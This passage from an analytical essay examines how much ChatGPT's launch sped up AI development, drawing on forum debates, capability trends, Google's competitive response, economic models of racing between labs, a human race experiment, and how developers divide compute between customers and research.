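Christiano suggested instead asking how much investment the launch brought forward, and by how long. If, without the launch, GPT-4 would have set off the same boom 15 weeks later, developers would have had about a third fewer chips at any given moment, and the launch would have moved the date by about 14 weeks. That is close to the top of Habryka's range, although it uses Christiano's assumption about GPT-4. An effect of one to four weeks requires that most of the spending would have come just as soon without either product. That is plausible for the first months, because OpenAI and Google already had enough money to keep working at nearly full speed, and neither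 could have built many more data centres by March.

The effect could be much larger if the launch changed how fast compute grows. If research compute would have only tripled each year without ChatGPT, the launch has moved the date by about six months so far, with ε at 1/2. After eight years the difference would be 16 months. Growth could have been that slow if investors had refused to fund ever larger training runs without seeing a popular product, and if no other product had persuaded them for years. The second condition is hard to believe because GPT-4 was so close to release.

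In another forum debate in 2023, a critic of Anthropic made the fairly large guess that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The critic treated an earlier release as if it were earlier research. OpenAI would have kept training models while it held ChatGPT back, so releasing a product three months early usually brings later models forward by less than three months.

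### Why nobody has measured the share

Habryka got to $10 billion through a series of guesses. AI investment might vary by about 50 percent from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation depends on how well products do. That puts the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to explain 8 to 20 percent of it to account for $10 billion. None of these figures came from data, and Habryka said they were very uncertain.

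Measuring the effect of ChatGPT's launch would require comparing developers it affected with developers it did not. Acemoglu and Linn could compare growing markets with shrinking ones in their study of medicines, but every AI developer and investor knew about ChatGPT within weeks. Investors also had other reasons to invest in AI around that time, including image generators, better chips and, soon after, GPT-4.

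The best evidence would be budgets from before the launch. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had planned in October 2022 how many chips to buy through 2025, the difference between those plans and what they bought would give an upper limit on the launch's effect. Few such plans are public, and the comparison would not separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's.

### Whether early progress slows later progress

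Christiano also argued that slowing AI down in 2022 would have gained less time than it seemed to, because it would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and developers would have spent less. Once developers noticed the mistake, they would have raised spending more abruptly and from a lower level. It is much easier to go from a $1 billion training run to a $10 billion one than from $10 billion to $100 billion. Developers would also have had simple improvements left to make, such as teaching models to follow instructions. ChatGPT's launch used up some of these easy gains early, so it should have slowed later progress a little.

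Christiano expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. If "most" means at least half, the 14 weeks above become seven or fewer.

However, this works better for ideas than for chips, because a method nobody applied in 2023 can still be used in 2025, but chips nobody ordered would not have been made, and neither would the factories to make them. If ChatGPT created much of the demand for chips, a world without it would have had fewer chips to use in catching up. A late boom would also have met the same shortages of factories and electricity that developers face now. Catching up also takes time, so if advanced AI arrives within a year or two, a world without the launch might not have caught up by then.

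*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed both of Christiano's arguments. Conjecture doubted that others would have built the same thing soon, because few researchers worked at the frontier and, before ChatGPT, they faced little market pressure. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. Developers trained models to do this only after the trick spread beyond a small group of hobbyists, who had known it for a few years. This is good evidence that an obvious improvement can go unused for years, but it also fits Christiano's view of overhangs, since developers made quick gains once they learned of the trick.

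Conjecture also argued that a small early gain has large effects later, because progress is exponential for a time. But under exponential growth alone, the lead in time stays the same. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, a product that makes it 10 percent longer puts AI about one month ahead. Twenty doublings later, AI is still about one month ahead, although a month then brings a far bigger improvement. The lead grows only if the product also raises the rate of growth, as in the case where compute quadruples instead of tripling.

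The two sides also disagreed about safety. Christiano thought losing a week early on did little harm, because few people were doing safety research in 2018 and most of the useful work would come later, on systems closer to being dangerous. Conjecture considered every new capability risky as long as nobody had a theory of which capabilities were safe. If Christiano is right, an overhang harms safety even when it delays advanced AI, because it shortens the later period when safety research is most useful.

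### Trends before and after the launch

If ChatGPT had sped up AI a great deal, the trends might have changed after November 2022. Training compute shows no such change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found that OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. But growth at such a rate becomes very expensive. Compute that quadruples every year grows 256-fold in four years, and a company that could fund the first year with money from a few patient backers could not have funded the fourth that way. The launch may have kept the trend going without making it steeper.

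Measured AI capabilities did not immediately improve faster either. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. METR's time horizons rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to about five minutes for GPT-4 a year later, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT launched. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon reached about nine minutes by November 2023, which is slower than a doubling every seven months. On its revised tasks, the leading models of November 2023 and March 2024 scored about four minutes, as GPT-4 had.

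Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up in April 2024, about 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 for this comparison and warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also finds a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. A delay of 17 months doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because investors need time to respond, and developers need time to install chips and train models on them.

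The date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for earlier models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, and if one of those is right, there was no sudden change.

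The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks.

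METR's measurements cover a longer period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) traced the seven-month doubling back to 2019. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, it again got seven months for 2019 to 2025. But it did not retest models from before 2023, and relied on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Three models are very few for establishing the trend before ChatGPT.

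METR's latest doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, but that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people are unlikely to explain such a large change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, although the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR introduced a bias by using more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

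These trends can't settle the dispute between Christiano and Habryka because the effects the two had in mind are too small to show up in them. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year. At that rate, four weeks of progress is about half a point and 16 weeks is less than two, while the 90 percent interval for GPT-4's score alone is more than 9 points wide. The trends do count against a claim that the launch doubled the pace of progress in released models within a year.

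### Other causes of the acceleration

The later acceleration has at least two possible causes besides the money that ChatGPT attracted. The first is reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months in 2024, developers used much more reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Any of these changes could have raised scores without an increase in total investment.

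AI's help with research may also have sped up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this explanation.

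The launch may have contributed to both causes. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, and developers ran them on chips that the boom helped pay for. Companies also improved their coding tools, which now speed up research, partly because customers were buying them. But researchers already had reasons to work on reasoning and coding before 2022, and they might have made the same discoveries at about the same time with fewer chips.

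It may also be impossible to divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. One participant in the 2023 discussion compared the problem to a company that neither of its two founders would have started alone. In that sense, each founder is responsible for the whole company. If reasoning models needed both a new training method and the chips bought during the boom, removing either one would have delayed them.

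## How a visible success sets off a race

When a new product becomes popular, competitors learn that people want it. Until then, a company with similar technology has reasons to wait, since a launch costs money, might embarrass the company and may attract few customers. Once a rival has succeeded, waiting means losing customers to it. Each company then gains by moving faster, whatever the others do. If they all speed up equally, nobody gets further ahead, but the technology arrives sooner.

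A race to launch products speeds up research only if companies also put more compute and people into research, and it harms safety if they accept more risk to save time. Google first responded to ChatGPT by launching products sooner and tolerating more risk, and the effect on its research became clear only later.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it announced LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes an interview that Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, gave in November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. When asked about letting people produce text and images in bulk without controls, Ghahramani said "the answer to that is no, not at this stage".

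At first Google remained cautious. Entrepreneur reported that when an employee asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity with LaMDA, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams onto new AI products, aiming for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019, returned for strategy meetings. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) quotes a New York Times report on an internal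 presentation, which listed more than 20 products for that year and described a "Green Lane" for faster ethics reviews. The presentation also included a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the word obviously meant "increase".

Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. Fortune (2023) reported that Google announced the result, Bard, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. A demonstration of Bard included a false statement about a space telescope, and Google's market value fell by about $100 billion, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, reportedly overruling a safety team that thought it wasn't ready.

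Google was responding to a loss it feared but had not suffered. The New York Times report put its search business at $149 billion. *The Future of Search* (MacKenzie, 2025) puts its search advertising revenue at nearly $200 billion in 2024, so either the threat was smaller than Google thought or its response worked.

Bard ran on LaMDA, so at first Google was mostly releasing technology it already had. Moving researchers onto products may have slowed some of its other work. But in 2023 Google also started work on a new family of models, Gemini. Two years later, Brin was pressing staff to win the race to artificial general intelligence, according to *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*.

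The pressure on research was even clearer in 2026. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that in April, Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Brin also pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. In August, Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of its AI division, Google DeepMind, with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been responsible for building Gemini into Google's products.

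These efforts did not immediately succeed. In August, Cai writes, Google had delayed its main new model by two months because the model still lagged behind rivals in tests, which staff partly blamed on a shortage of chips. The immediate spur in April was a preview of a powerful model, not a mass-market product. Once companies are competing this closely, a rival's research can alarm them before many customers have used the result.

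### DeepSeek and rivalry between states

Governments can react in a similar way. Few people outside the industry noticed when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model, R1, and its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries".

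The alarm came a month after the report on V3 and within days of the app's success. The timing suggests visibility mattered, although R1 was also a real advance on V3.

But the United States was already competing with China. It had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, six days before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek's success probably made it harder to argue for slowing down, but it didn't cause either decision.

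### Why companies race faster than they would agree to

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models three companies during the period between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts. Each company picks a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. In choosing, a company weighs several things:

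- Future profits are worth slightly more if they come sooner, by 0.25 percent a month.
- One company wins a prize, commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end. Each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.
- A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

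A company that speeds up risks its rivals' value as well as its own, but it considers only its own. With three equal companies, it therefore counts only a third of the expected loss it causes.

Gan calculates a hurdle for each case, meaning the smallest reduction in danger that would justify one more month of delay:

- hurdle for a racing company = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π
- hurdle under a common rule = r

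N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ (kappa) is the advantage of a month's head start (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The danger is the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe.

The first term is N × r because a company that counts only a third of the danger needs three times the reduction before it will wait. The second term is the value of getting ahead of the other companies. Together they come to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule sets the same research share for every company to maximise their combined value. Some company will win the prize at any speed, so the prize doesn't affect the choice of speed and the hurdle is only 0.25 percent a month.

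The table gives the results. The 37 months come from applying the paper's formula to the research share in that row.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
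| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Competition for the prize and disregard for rivals' losses reinforce each other. A company that ignores the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals is much more willing to take risks to win the prize, so removing either cause slows the race a great deal.

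### Where the 18 and 69 months come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their compute on research. The paper then calculates how much a head start would have to matter for companies to choose that share. It does not measure how strong competition actually is.

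The 69-month figure depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule allows 0.72 percent of compute for research, and the paper's formula gives a period of about 48 months. A racing company's hurdle is then about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. The result also requires that delay makes AI safer. If safety knowledge didn't build up over time, a slower company would only spend longer exposed to danger, and even a common rule would not slow research.

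The model fits poorly when the chance of catastrophe is low. Below about 12 percent, companies in the model would put more than half of their compute into research even with no reward for coming first. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues, reasonably, that the risk during a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. Still, for anyone who puts that risk at 10 percent, the model can explain the race without a contest for first place.

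The other failure occurs if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then so concentrated that companies have a reason to hurry through it, and no value of κ makes 50 percent a stable choice. When the period is 9 months and its rivals choose 50 percent, a company does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can than by matching them. If κ keeps its original value instead, all three companies race at the maximum of 95 percent.

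The companies in the model also earn nothing from customers during the period, so the model can't show how much customers fund a race or whether a popular product started it.

### Whether it helps to see what rivals are doing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) suggests that a public success is dangerous partly because it reveals a team's capabilities to its rivals. The paper models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

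*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, suggests the opposite. In Gan's summary, two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back. The two results may differ because the companies in the newer model can respond to each other over time. If each can see that the other is holding back, it has less reason to speed up. A public product helps them see this only if it reflects what the company has built, and companies may keep their best models private.

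Full openness would have a larger effect. Gan calculates that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the prize would no longer give them a reason to hurry. Each company's research would also bring all of them closer to danger together, so each would weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of earlier arrival. They would slow to the pace of the common rule even if no such rule existed. By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, does not slow the race in the model.

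Gan notes that real publication comes late, leaves out private work and reaches foreign rivals. Another problem is that the model averages the companies' research, so three companies that share all their findings progress no faster than one company working alone that devotes the same proportion of its resources to research. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating one another's experiments and let them combine ideas, so progress could speed up even if each company spent less on research.

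Past publications also came from one company at a time. Google published the transformer in 2017. MacKenzie reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw its value the next day and began promoting it inside the company. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which alarmed Google. DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had trained the model, and its American rivals became more worried about losing. These cases show why a company might not want to go first, though they don't show what would happen if every company published everything.

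### An experiment with pairs of players

These models assume that people respond to a race by calculating their own advantage. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other participant.

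In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent chose. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if they had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if they had chosen it in fewer.

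From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other groups. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 nor their prediction that attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often people chose Unsafe.

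They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the statistical model the researchers had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. But this held only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

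Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The danger also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in Gan's model it falls on everyone. People might take risks even more often when others share the danger, but Fernández Domingos and Han did not test that.

### Whether one careful company makes much difference

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that a careful company could stay among the leaders and develop advanced AI more safely than its rivals would. One objection is that another leading company speeds up the race. In a 2023 forum debate, the critic who blamed Anthropic for bringing advanced AI forward by three to five months argued that each new feature it released forced OpenAI to release something better. The critic also thought that a careful company would have to compromise its principles to attract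 investors and staff, and would oppose rules that slowed it down.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed that such a company adds some pressure but thought the effect was small when many others were already competing. Karnofsky also thought the company might do more good than harm if it took safety more seriously and reached advanced AI first. Karnofsky had been more worried about acceleration in mid-2022, but one more competitor seemed to matter less after ChatGPT set off the race, though Karnofsky remained ambivalent.

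The critic replied that there were few competitors. In mid-2023, only OpenAI and Anthropic had released top-level models, and Google had not been a serious rival for months. The critic also distrusted the argument that others would have done the same anyway, because each new company shows investors that competing is possible.

In Gan's model, how much the number of companies matters depends on whether an extra company adds to the total danger. In the main version, the industry's total danger is fixed at a given research share, so a new company takes over part of it from the others. In the alternative, every company adds its own danger. The table applies the paper's formulas to both versions.

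| Companies racing | Hurdle, total danger fixed | Length of the period, total danger fixed | Hurdle, each company adds danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 27.7 months | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 18.0 months | 8.3% a month |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 14.6 months | 8.0% a month |

If total danger is fixed, a third company shortens the period by almost ten months, which supports the critic. If each company adds its own danger, a third company raises the hurdle only slightly and a fourth lowers it. The second assumption suits this debate better, because a new company doesn't make its rivals' systems any safer.

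Gan also calculates what happens if one of three companies cuts its research to almost nothing. The other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent and, by the paper's formula, take about 20 months instead of 18. On this evidence, Karnofsky was right that one company speeds up the others only a little. But the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, mostly because one fewer company is building dangerous systems quickly. Whether a careful company should join therefore depends more on how much safer its own work is than on how much it speeds up its rivals.

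The calculation leaves out the critic's point about investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also gives the critic some support. According to Gan, it finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

Anthropic's history gives mixed evidence. The company has said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it then. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so one company's restraint did not prevent the race. By 2026, however, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and its Mythos preview was pushing Google to move faster. Google would have felt some pressure without Anthropic, because OpenAI was ahead of it too. But Karnofsky's argument works best for a company that keeps up with its rivals, and by then others were trying to catch Anthropic.

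## Whether serving customers takes compute and staff away from research

A company with a fixed number of chips can serve more customers only by doing less research. OpenAI ran into this limit in March 2025, when demand for ChatGPT's new image generator exceeded what the company's chips could support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, and that this was "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect* reports that Altman described it as borrowing from research and said OpenAI had also slowed some features.

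A short surge like this probably delays research only a little. Suppose a company uses half its research chips to serve customers for a month. With ε at 1/2, research slows to 71 percent of its usual pace, so the company ends the month about nine days behind. A lasting shift towards customers would delay research much more, and company accounts give some idea of whether one has happened.

### How companies divide their compute

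Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so research made up 60 percent of the combined spending. The research figure comes from a press report of Anthropic's training costs. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue. It calls the estimates somewhat speculative because second-hand reports don't show exactly how a company classifies its costs.

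The filing for Anthropic's share offering later made it possible to check this. Gan calculates from it that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 40 percent, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

That 73 percent includes free users, employees' own use of Anthropic's models, and some safety work, as well as research. It is also a share of dollars, which can differ from the share of chips if some chips cost more than others. Even so, paying customers took a smaller share of the compute budget in 2026 than in 2025, although Anthropic earned over three times as much from them in half a year as Epoch AI estimates it earned in all of 2025.

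By contrast, the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research and development fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan cites.

Epoch AI has firmer figures for two smaller developers, Minimax and Z.ai, because both published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Company and period | Research compute ($m) | Compute for customers ($m) | Research as a share of the two |
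| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

Of the three companies, Anthropic had the lowest research share and by far the largest research budget. Three companies are too few to establish that customers caused the difference, but they show that research share alone is a poor guide to how much research a company does.

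Gan reports that safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. If research uses two thirds of the company's compute, that is about 4 percent of the total.

### Whether customers or researchers go short

Customers and researchers compete directly for compute only if they can use the same chips, and at Anthropic they mostly can. Gan quotes the company describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But Anthropic also warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with equipment poorly suited to them.

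Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), that the company holds daily meetings to allocate compute among model development, internal use and customers. According to the automatic transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, he said there was "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if that made it harder to serve customers. He also said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more by selling the compute its employees use.

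Rao did not say how high the floor was. For compute above it, each team explains what it would do with more, and the company weighs the returns, so chips that researchers wanted can still go to customers. But Anthropic states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. So research at Anthropic has at least sometimes used compute that customers would have paid for.

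Better models may also have eased the conflict. Rao said that each recent version of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, processed text more efficiently than the one before, so serving the same customers takes fewer chips. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks. The efficiency gains may partly explain why paying customers' share of compute fell while sales rose.

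### Staff conflicts at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers have complained that the company prioritizes ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, describes how OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind its chatbot. Researchers have to ask top executives for compute, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas.

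The report names three people who left over the change, and their complaints differ:

- Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who led work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knows. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders refused requests for more compute and staff.
- Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had the job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Two people familiar with her exit said that she had been given an "impossible" mission. She joined Anthropic.
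- Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

Only Tworek's case is mainly about research losing compute. Tworek's explanation, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, was that risky basic research was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. But people familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach on scientific grounds and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising.

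These disputes are also hard to describe as conflicts between products and research. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators, which are products, felt neglected too. The language models that got the resources are OpenAI's main route to more capable AI, so improving them is capability research even when the immediate aim is a better chatbot. The disputes show that ChatGPT affected which research OpenAI did, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI did less research overall.

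Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the criticism and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment. His claim is hard to reconcile with the estimate that all research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, unless he counts nearly all of that work as foundational or its share has risen since.

Researchers who leave an established developer can join a company that has no customers yet. Fortune (2026) points out that such companies can give most of their compute to research, while established developers have to both train new models and serve existing users. However, the new companies may struggle to get enough chips because Nvidia gives priority to its biggest buyers, so a researcher who moves to one may get a larger share of a much smaller amount of compute.

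### The break-even rule

Customers slow research only if they reduce its share of compute by a larger factor than their money raises the total. This does not happen if they pay for at least as much compute as they use. Suppose investors will buy a company $10 billion of compute a year whether or not it has customers. The company attracts paying customers, who bring in $10 billion and need $5 billion of compute, and free users, who need another $2 billion. The table compares the results with ε = 1/2.

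| Situation | Total compute ($bn) | Used by customers ($bn) | Left for research ($bn) | Pace of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No customers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Customers arrive before any new chips | 10 | 7 | 3 | 55% |
| Half the revenue goes on compute | 15 | 7 | 8 | 89% |
| All the revenue goes on compute | 20 | 7 | 13 | 114% |

Serving customers neither speeds up nor slows research when the company spends $7 billion of its revenue on compute. Above that amount, it speeds research up, even though customers use a large share of the chips.

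Anthropic seems to be well above break-even. In the first half of 2026, its customers paid $16.3 billion and its compute bill was $8.9 billion. If paying customers used at most 27 percent of that compute, they used at most about $2.4 billion of it. Free users add to the cost, but revenue was nearly twice the entire compute bill, including research. OpenAI also had money left in 2025 after subtracting the cost of serving its customers, though that cost may not include some or all of its spending on free users.

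The same rule can be applied to OpenAI's recent growth. Research's share of its compute fell from about three quarters to half between 2024 and 2025, while its total compute grew about fourfold a year, so its research compute grew about 2.7-fold. Some of the growth in compute would have happened without customers, because investors were paying for much of it. Without customers, OpenAI might also have kept research at three quarters of its compute. In that case, customers sped up its research only if its total compute would have grown less than 2.7-fold without them. These figures are rough because the shares are based on spending and the growth on numbers of chips.

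Serving customers is most likely to slow research while demand is rising quickly, because revenue can arrive long before the chips it pays for. Rao said that a company can't order a gigawatt of compute and have it the next week. OpenAI faced this problem when demand for its image generator surged.

An industry-wide chip shortage could prolong the problem. If factories are already at full capacity, developers as a group can't both serve more customers and do more research unless they take chips from other industries. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman said "there just is not going to be enough compute in the world" for all the demand. Perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents at the time, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

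### From a research share to an arrival date

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a formula for how much a lower research share delays AI:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀ / x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the research share at full speed (50 percent in Gan's scenario), and T₀ is the time the company then takes to get from the Automated Coder to the endpoint (18 months). T is the time it takes with a different research share, x. γ (gamma) is the rate at which research compute, raised to the power ε, grows. Compute in the scenario doubles every six months, so when ε is 1/2 this quantity doubles every twelve months.

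The idea behind the formula is that a slower company has to do the same total amount of research, but does less of it each month. For a company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In 18 months, research capacity at full speed grows by a factor of 2^(18/12), or 2.83. Subtracting 1 gives 1.83, which measures the total research needed.
2. Halving the share divides each month's research by √2, so the company needs √2 times as much growth to compensate: 1.83 × 1.41 = 2.59.
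3. Adding the 1 back gives 3.59. At one doubling a year, capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor.

The next table applies the formula to other shares. The last column shows what would happen if compute stopped growing but a company at full speed still took 18 months.

| Research share | Months to the endpoint | Months if compute doesn't grow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 40% | 19.3 | 20.1 |
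| 25% | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| 15% | 25.4 | 32.9 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 56.9 |

At full speed, each additional percentage point of research share saves about three days. Even a company that cuts its research by 90% takes less than twice as long.

The formula takes the growth of compute as given, so it counts the chips customers use but leaves out the chips bought with their payments. The same model can include both if the growth of compute depends on customers. Suppose a company with no customers puts 95 percent of its compute into capability research, but its compute never grows. Starting with the same number of chips, it takes 23 months. A company that uses 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and only 25 percent for research takes 22.1 months if its compute doubles every six months.

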